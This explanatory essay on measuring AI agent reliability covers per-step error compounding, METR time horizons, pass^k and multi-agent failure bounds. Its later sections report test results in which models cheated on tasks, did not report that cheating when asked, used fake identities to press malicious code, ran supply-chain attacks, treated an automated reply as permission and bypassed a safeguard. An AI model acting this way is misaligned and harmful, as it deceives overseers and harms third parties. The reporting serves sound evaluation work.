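| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

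To complete 99.9% of 500-step tasks, the agent needs a per-step error rate of 1 − 0.999^(1/500), or about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is one wrong step in half a million.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument famous at a debate in March 2023, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". His steps were the word fragments that a language model produces one after another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from similar assumptions and drew nearly the opposite lesson. They solved the formula for the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s:

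H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. The gain is less than one percentage point and would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete a task ten times longer with the same chance of success. LeCun's arithmetic was correct, but his conclusion depended on the error rate per step, e, staying high, and e has since fallen a long way.

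### A half-life for agents

Steps are awkward to count, since one agent may do in a single tool call what another does in five. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced them with time. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the work a skilled human would need. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard rate. It gives the agent a half-life h, like a radioactive isotope's, and a chance of completing a task of length t equal to

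S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The half-life also fixes the length of task that the agent can complete with any other probability p:

T(p) = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.322 times its half-life, and the length for 99% success is about a seventieth of its half-life. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours can therefore handle tasks of about 3.9 hours at 80% reliability, 10 minutes at 99% and 0.6 seconds at 99.999%.

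A 12-hour half-life corresponds to 0.058 failures per hour of human work. Meeting aviation's limit for a major failure condition, 10⁻⁵ per hour, would require a half-life of about 69,000 hours, or some 35 years of full-time work. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because most of these failures are test tasks left undone or done wrongly, while aviation's limit applies to harm.

### The prediction against METR's measurements

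Ord was reinterpreting data from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it gives each agent a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks while being timed. METR then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which this curve crosses those success rates. Both are measured in human time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so neither horizon is the time an agent can work unattended.

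If agents had a constant hazard, their 80% horizon would be about a third of their 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which he judged close enough given the noisy data. Later models have deviated further from this prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model on METR's older task suite. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

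The newer suite has 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, to which the last column here adds the constant-hazard prediction:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min (21–105 min) | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min (32–132 min) | 114 min |
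| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 70 min (27–170 min) | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min (52–159 min) | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min (24–109 min) | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 186 min (96–402 min) | 336 min |

METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, so Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is better read as "at least 16 hours". If the chance of failure per unit of time were constant, even a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of more than five hours, but the measured one is 3 hours 6 minutes.

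All six measured values fall short. For most of the models the gap is within the margin of error, and because the models attempted the same tasks, the six shortfalls are weaker evidence than six independent results would be. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, reported the same pattern. It found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard implies a factor of about three.

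The 80% figures also depend heavily on the task suite and the fitted curve. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon rose from 27 to 49 minutes between the two suites, though the model had not changed. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) traced part of the problem to easy tasks. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently everywhere. When METR's analyst changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and cut their 50% horizons by up to 35%. With the largest change to each, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of 140 minutes and a 50% horizon of 7.8 hours, almost the ratio a constant hazard predicts. A single curve may not produce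 both changes, but any one model's shortfall from that prediction could be partly an artefact of the fit.

Newer measurements have not settled the question. METR last updated its tracker in May 2026. In June, it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated on some tasks. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not endorse any of these figures or report an 80% horizon.

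### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

A simple mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the shortfall even if the hazard were constant within every task. Take an invented agent whose half-life is 2 hours on half of its tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate on tasks of length t is the average of two decay curves:

S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t/2) + ½ × 2^(−t/40)

This average falls to 80% at about 82 minutes and to 50% at about 6.5 hours. With a single half-life of 6.5 hours, the 80% horizon would be 125 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is shorter because the hard tasks cause nearly all the early failures, while the 50% horizon stays long because the agent still completes most of the easy tasks at 6.5 hours. Both horizons are close to those measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are 90 minutes and 6.4 hours.

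METR's data show this kind of mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Ord had warned in a footnote that averaging tasks with different hazards would make the overall hazard appear to fall with task length.

How far the mixture lowers the 80% horizon depends on the statistical model. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, treated METR's tasks like exam questions, each with its own difficulty. For a model that was apparently Opus 4.5, he estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes on tasks drawn at random from those of the same length, because very hard tasks lower the average. METR's own figure at the time was 42 minutes. METR's researchers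 replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, and Moss accepted that he had been wrong to describe it as a curve for typical ones. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice METR's, and he suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty. Even at a reliability of only 80%, analysts working from much the same runs disagreed by a factor of more than ten.

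### Extrapolating to high reliability

A buyer who needs 99% or 99.999% reliability might try to read the corresponding task length off the fitted curve. The three curves below are for an agent with Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours. The first assumes a constant hazard. The second is METR's formula, a log-logistic curve. The third is a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when the hazard rises or falls steadily over time. The second and third also pass through the measured 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

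| Chance of success | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 3.9 h | 70 min | 70 min |
| 90% | 1.8 h | 18 min | 15 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 19 s | 7 s |
| 99.9% | 62 s | 0.4 s | 0.06 s |
| 99.999% | 0.6 s | 0.2 ms | 0.005 ms |

The last two curves agree at both measured points but differ by a factor of about 35 at 99.999%, where the constant hazard allows tasks thousands of times longer than either. The bottom row also doesn't describe real work, since no one can give an agent a task that takes a person a fifth of a millisecond.

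Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull and log-logistic curves to METR's results and found that each fitted seven language models better than the other did, so the data don't favour either curve. Ord then dropped his assumption that the hazard rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he noted that the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, is one-twentieth as long under the fitted Weibull curve as under the log-logistic. He called horizons at that level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

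METR publishes no horizon above 80%. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with errors in the tasks or their scoring far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR's horizons also apply only to the kind of work it tests. By the same method, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam reported that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

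### Whether the hazard changes during a task

Hamilton's Weibull fits gave a shape parameter between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a value below 1 means it falls over time. Hamilton took the results to mean that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have survived, and that the hazard falls even faster for people. If so, failure would be least likely in the later hours of a long task.

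METR's recent curves of success rate against task length don't establish whether agents grow more or less reliable during a task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards would produce exactly the same curve, and so would some mixture of tasks with rising hazards. All six models in METR's recent data meet this condition.

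Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant within a task. If it is, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so the curve for the chance of two successes should look like the single-run curve with every task length halved. The two curves should lie further apart than this if the hazard falls during a task, because the second hour is then safer than the first, and closer together if the hazard rises.

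Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to tens of thousands of METR's runs. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older release, the intervals from runs launched at different times all lay entirely in the range that indicates a rising hazard. The evidence for a rising hazard was weaker in the newer release and disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that people had timed. The test also assumes that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty. Because METR never runs the same task at several lengths, an apparently rising hazard might only mean that longer tasks are harder for an agent than expected from the time people take.

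*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs in which task length was varied directly, and success fell as tasks grew longer. Of the three shapes of decline compared, geometric decay, which independent steps produce, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. These abrupt failures are more worrying for anyone setting a reliability target, because a tester who stops short of that length would record an almost flawless agent.

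### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate per step stays constant over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is an error in carrying out a known procedure.

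All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error by the 15th turn in more than half its runs. If errors were independent across turns, that would imply an average accuracy of at most about 95% per turn.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the models' conversation histories at a chosen rate and measured accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 remained almost perfect, while smaller ones became less accurate as the conversation grew. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell for models of every size, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Language models are trained to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of mistakes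 is likely to contain more.

Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it doesn't lower the chance of a perfect run or change the outcome of a task that a single mistake ruins. It matters for tasks that could survive a few errors, because one error makes the next more likely and leaves the agent less able to recover.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Qwen3's reasoning versions were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the history were all wrong or all correct. Removing old turns from the history also helped models without such training, but telling them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If its steps were independent,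 GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about 10⁻⁴ per step. That rate was very low for 2025 but still about 50 times too high to complete 99.9% of 500-step tasks, even when each step is only a lookup and a sum.

Real agents' errors also compound in other ways. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures. In one, coding agents in long sessions reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed. In another, web agents' success rate fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history, mostly because the agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

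### Recovery

The formula also errs in the pessimistic direction, because it treats every mistake as final. A programmer who introduces a bug sees a test fail and fixes it. Suppose an agent, or a separate check, catches and repairs a fraction r of wrong steps before they do damage. The chance of success becomes

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if it repairs none of its mistakes, 90% of the time if it repairs 90% of them, and 99% of the time if it repairs 99%. Having several copies of the agent vote on each step can also lower the error rate, provided the copies don't make the same mistakes.

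Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much more likely to change course after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. The models still struggled when the environment gave no clear sign that they had made a mistake. An external check can provide that sign. On TravelPlanner, a test of making travel plans under many constraints, GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding formal verifiers and critics raised the best result to about 65%. Programs can check budgets and dates exactly, but few can assess whether a military plan is sound.

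Repair may also explain why people do comparatively well on long tasks. In METR's data, humans had about a 50% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he noted that pooling people of different ability would give a similar curve.

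Meeting a high reliability target depends mostly on the check that catches the agent's mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps can complete 99.9% of 500-step tasks only if the check misses no more than two in every 10,000 mistakes. That is a probability of failure on demand of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band. An agent that reviews its own work is unlikely to reach this level, because whatever led it to misread an instruction may also lead it to approve the result.

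### Irreversible actions

An agent can recover from some errors by rewriting a paragraph or restoring a file from backup, but it can't take back an email that someone has read, and it may not be able to reverse a payment or recover a database that had no backup. If an action can't be undone, r is zero once the agent has taken it.

A few irreversible actions can dominate the risk of a long task. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps and makes a mistake on one step in a thousand. On 497 of the steps, mistakes are reversible, and the agent catches and undoes 99.9% of them. The other three steps are a payment, a deletion and a message to a customer, which it can't undo.

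- Expected uncorrected errors on the 497 reversible steps: 497 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.0005
- Expected errors on the three irreversible steps: 3 × 10⁻³ = 0.003

The three irreversible steps make up 0.6% of the work but account for about six-sevenths of the remaining errors. Improving the agent's ability to repair its mistakes would therefore hardly change the total. If a person or program that catches 99% of mistakes had to approve those three steps first, their contribution to the total would fall to 0.00003.

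METR's horizons provide little information about this kind of risk. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a passage in which METR's researchers list "unpunishing" among the ways their tasks differ from real ones. An agent that breaks something halfway through a task and repairs it before the end gets full marks, but in a live system the same run might have cut off customers for an hour. A benchmark also allows an agent to start the whole task again, which is impossible in a live system once the first attempt has sent a payment.

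The check has to cover more than the final command. An agent might copy one digit of an account number wrongly at step 40 and make the payment, otherwise correctly, at step 300. Anyone could have fixed the digit during the 260 steps in between, before it did any harm. Checking only whether the agent has permission to pay would miss the error, so the check also needs to compare the account number with the original invoice before the money leaves.

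## Why pass rates do not add up to system-level assurance

To estimate the risk in that payment, a buyer would need to know how often the agent copies a digit wrongly and how often the check catches the error. Developers usually publish a pass rate instead, the share of benchmark runs that an agent completes successfully. A pass rate averages over easy and hard tasks, counts every failure equally and usually describes one agent working alone, so nobody can calculate from it how often a particular harm occurs.

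### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a shop is choosing between two refund agents that both pass 90% of their runs on a benchmark. The erratic agent, like Agent A earlier, has a 90% success rate on every task. The patchy agent, like Agent B, always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

Retrying helps only the erratic agent, and only if a program can detect a failed refund before any money moves. If a tester finds that the patchy agent always fails on orders paid for partly with a gift card, the shop can send those orders to staff and let the agent handle the rest. Rules like this would not help with the erratic agent.

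Two measures based on repeated runs tell these agents apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If s is the agent's success rate on a task, then

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

pass^k = the average over tasks of sᵏ

| | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | 90% | 90% |
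| Pass@8 | 99.999999% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Chance of completing eight different tasks, drawn at random | 43% | 43% |

Code-generation benchmarks use pass@k because automatic tests can identify a working program among k attempts. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, along with a customer-service benchmark, for jobs where the agent must handle the same request correctly every time. A second language model plays the customer. Every run of a task starts with the same database and customer instructions, but the conversation varies.

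Raising an observed success rate to the power k gives too high an estimate of pass^k, because lucky tasks gain more from this than unlucky ones lose. *τ-bench* instead counts combinations. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% pass rate would give 64%.

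Pass^8 measures success on the same task repeated eight times. If a shop's next eight customers bring different requests, either agent has a 43% chance of serving them all correctly. The mean pass rate is therefore enough to predict how many failures to expect, provided that the benchmark has the same mix of tasks as the shop. Pass^k adds information about how the failures cluster, which determines whether retrying or rerouting will help. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, separates clustering from the overall failure rate by dividing pass^3 by the mean pass rate. The erratic agent would score 0.81 on that ratio and the patchy agent 1.

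### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues carried this approach furthest. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and other safety-critical fields, and found four recurring concerns: consistency (whether a system behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes with disturbances), predictability (whether anyone can tell when it will fail), and safety (how much harm its failures do). They then defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. In the table, s is the share of a task's runs that succeed, c is the agent's stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

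| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2s − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs, which measures how far the frequencies of each type of action differ |
| | Order of actions | 1 − the average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divided by the longer run's length |
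| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by its mean, averaged over these resources |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with renamed fields and changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Wording | Accuracy on paraphrased tasks ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
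| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between confidence and success rate, after grouping tasks by confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − the average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 − the average weight of the worst violation, over tasks that have one |

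The consistency score is the average of outcomes, actions and resources, with the two action metrics sharing a third of the weight. Robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score alone. The overall score averages these three dimensions. Safety has a separate score:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics so that higher accuracy doesn't automatically raise them. As a result, an agent that fails every task on every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. The overall score describes how an agent fails, so readers also need its accuracy to know how often it fails.

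The researchers acknowledge that the metrics don't measure reliability in the classical engineering sense, which requires a definition of failure, an operational profile and operating conditions that nobody has yet settled for agents. They offer the metrics as something to measure in the meantime.

### Results by dimension

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted the 26 τ-bench airline tasks whose answer keys had passed a check, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers ran every task five times under normal conditions, then repeated the tasks with paraphrased instructions, injected faults and altered data formats.

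Outcome consistency was low for all models. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put it between 30% and 75% in *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the paper with 14 models. That range is only approximate because, according to the final paper, readers found a mistake in the calculation as an earlier preprint stated it. A score of C means that two runs of the same task end the same way with probability (1 + C)/2. At face value, two runs agreed between 65% and 88% of the time. Even these figures may be too high, because the scores are based on only five runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 on the paper's formula, although its true score is 0.

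Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but perform them in a different order. This makes audits harder because a sequence of actions that a reviewer approves may never recur. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

Most models scored near the maximum for handling tool faults, but the test was easier than it sounds. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries up to three times after a fault, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovering. If the experiments ran that way, all three retries failed after about a tenth of the faults, so the agent had to handle an error on only about 2% of its calls. Models also did well when data formats changed, but the researchers say the changes they tested cover only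 part of what agents encounter in use.

Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. GPT-4o rewrote each task to read like an ordinary message, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but kept all the information. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline request in τ-bench can lead to only a few valid tool calls, however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, they suggest, a slightly different reading of the question can start the agent on a different web search and take it further off course with each step.

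To measure predictability, the researchers asked each model after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Recent models, especially Claude models, gave ratings closer to their actual success rates. But a model can be well calibrated in this sense and still be unable to tell which tasks it got wrong. If the erratic refund agent reported 90% confidence every time, its calibration would be perfect and its Brier-based score would be 0.91, but staff who used those ratings to decide which half of its work to check would do no better than if they picked cases at random. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were about as little help in finding failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had some ability to single out their own. On GAIA, most models had some of this ability, but newer models were no better at it than older ones.

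Newer models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA over the two years, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

The study's small scope limits these findings. Its τ-bench score covers only 26 airline tasks, so each task accounts for nearly 4% of the score. The researchers also note that they used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, relied on a language model to judge safety, and made subjective choices of metric. They turned off random sampling, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

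### Whether capability brings reliability with it

Rabanser and colleagues argue that while agents remain imperfect, two equally accurate ones can need quite different safeguards, as the two refund agents do. They accept that a model that is right every time is also consistent, unaffected by wording and justified in its confidence, which might suggest that developers need only keep raising accuracy. But they say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

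Rabanser and colleagues put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They acknowledge that a straight line through their own results would reach 100% reliability in three years, but they reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Progress could still be steady if each step is equally hard. The essay does not estimate the pace, but if developers cut the failure rate tenfold every year or two, agents could pass the threshold within a decade.

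Some newer evidence favours the sceptic. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated attack on a company network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so these results show no sign of an erratic stage between consistent failure and consistent success as capability increased.

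This was a single task, though, and a setup error gave the newer models more initial access than AISI intended. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed on 12 runs in a row about 7% of the time. The outcome-consistency formula gives all three models a perfect score of 1 on this task, and Sol gets that score because it failed every run.

### Severity, and harm on the way to a pass

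A pass rate also counts a formatting error and a destructive action as one failure each. GAIA scores answers by exact match, with some allowance for formatting, so an agent can lose a point for presenting a correct answer badly. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix, while the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents.

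Weighting failures by severity only partly solves the problem. With the researchers' weights of 0.25 for a low-severity violation and 1 for a high-severity one, an agent with minor violations on 4% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, and so does an agent with severe violations on 1% of tasks. One deleted database therefore counts the same as four minor slips. Aviation prevents such trade-offs by setting a separate limit for each severity class. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall score and recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

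Some harmful runs are scored as passes. τ-bench compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that skips the identity check and then changes the right booking passes. In security tests, an agent may reach the goal by attacking something outside the test. AISI calls such out-of-scope actions cheating. It found that every model it tested for this attempted to cheat, and that models didn't reliably report it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

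In July 2026, agents attempting an AISI cybersecurity challenge took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), there were 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

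The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI says the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions acted the same way.

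Ten runs in 122 is 8%, but the rate varied widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, in 35. The other five models had none in 44 attempts. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A confidence interval that treated the 122 runs as independent would therefore be too narrow.

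AISI later tested similar behaviour in a simulation that could not affect live systems, again with the filters off. It reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra carried such an attack through in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which parts of the environment were in scope. It often sent a request for permission first, and sometimes treated the automated reply, which told it to use its judgement, as approval. AISI's main reservation is that a model may have behaved differently if it detected signs of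 a simulation.

The same two models ranked in the opposite order on another set of simulated tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags of severity three or higher for Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. Astra's flagged actions included using an extracted credential to read messages and altering a script to bypass a safeguard.

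| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | Cheating | 12.6% of runs | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, Claude Mythos Preview 7.8% |
| AISI's simulation | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.5 0% |
| AISI's runs with live internet | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 1 run in 35 (3%) | Mythos 5: 9 in 43 (21%); five others: 0 in 44 |
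| Simulated tasks that Socket reports | A flag of severity three or higher | 73 flags | GPT-6 Astra: 34 flags in 54,218 tasks (0.06%) |

If Sol did the same number of simulated tasks as Astra, its rates range from 0.13% to 12.6%, a factor of more than 90. These figures don't contradict one another, because each test gave the agents different work and counted different actions, and AISI chose conditions that would draw out what the models could do. An operator can't multiply any of these rates by its own number of tasks to predict incidents, because none of the tests sampled that operator's work. OpenAI states in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its own tests does not establish reliability across settings.

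### From component rates to a system rate

An operator that has measured every agent on representative work still has to combine the results. Suppose four agents process a company's invoices. One reads the invoice, another matches it to an order, a third checks the supplier's bank details and a fourth schedules the payment. If agent i fails on a share pᵢ of invoices, then

P(all four succeed) ≥ 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)

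If four agents in a chain each fail on 1% of invoices, all four succeed on at least 96% of them, however the failures are related. The share rises to 99% if all four fail on the same invoices. Component rates alone can't narrow this range, and it widens as the chain grows. It runs from 60% to 99% with 40 such agents, and from zero to 99% with 100.

The formula also requires each agent's failure rate on the inputs it receives inside the chain. The matching agent may have passed its benchmark on clean, correct invoice data, but in use it receives whatever the reading agent produces. Its benchmark failure rate applies to different inputs, so using it in the formula doesn't give a valid bound.

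Even with the right rates, the bound covers only the case in which every agent does its own job correctly. The company wants to know whether the right supplier gets the right money on the right day, which requires another term:

P(system fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + q

Here q is the probability that every agent meets its own specification and the system still fails. Suppose the reading agent writes dates with the day first, and the scheduling agent reads them with the month first. Each passes all its own tests, but together they turn 5 March into 3 May. The same silent error affects 132 of the 365 dates in a year. Dates with a day above 12 produce an impossible month, which a program can detect.

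No test of a single agent measures q. The Warsaw overrun and the two 737 MAX accidents count toward q because the software followed its requirements each time. Agents that communicate in ordinary language create many more places for such mismatches than programs with a fixed data format. Rabanser and colleagues point out that when one agent invents a fact, the next may accept it as a premise. They list the conditions under which groups of agents amplify or dampen errors as an open research question. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts for others. Nobody had designed this connection, so nobody could have listed it among the interfaces to check.

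Testing the whole chain from invoice to payment does cover q, at least for the invoices in the test. This gives a failure probability per task, which the company must multiply by its volume. At 10⁻⁴ per task, or 99.99% success, a company that processes 10,000 invoices a day should expect one failure a day on average.

| Failure probability per task | 100 tasks a day | 10,000 tasks a day | 1,000,000 tasks a day |
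|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1 a day | 100 a day | 10,000 a day |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 every 100 days | 1 a day | 100 a day |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 every 27 years | 1 every 100 days | 1 a day |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a range of 99.9% to 99.999% for autonomous work, which for this company would mean an average of between ten failures a day and one every ten days. An average of one failure a day could mean roughly one each day, which a clerk corrects the next morning, or 365 on a single day of the year, when every copy of the reading agent fails on a new invoice layout.

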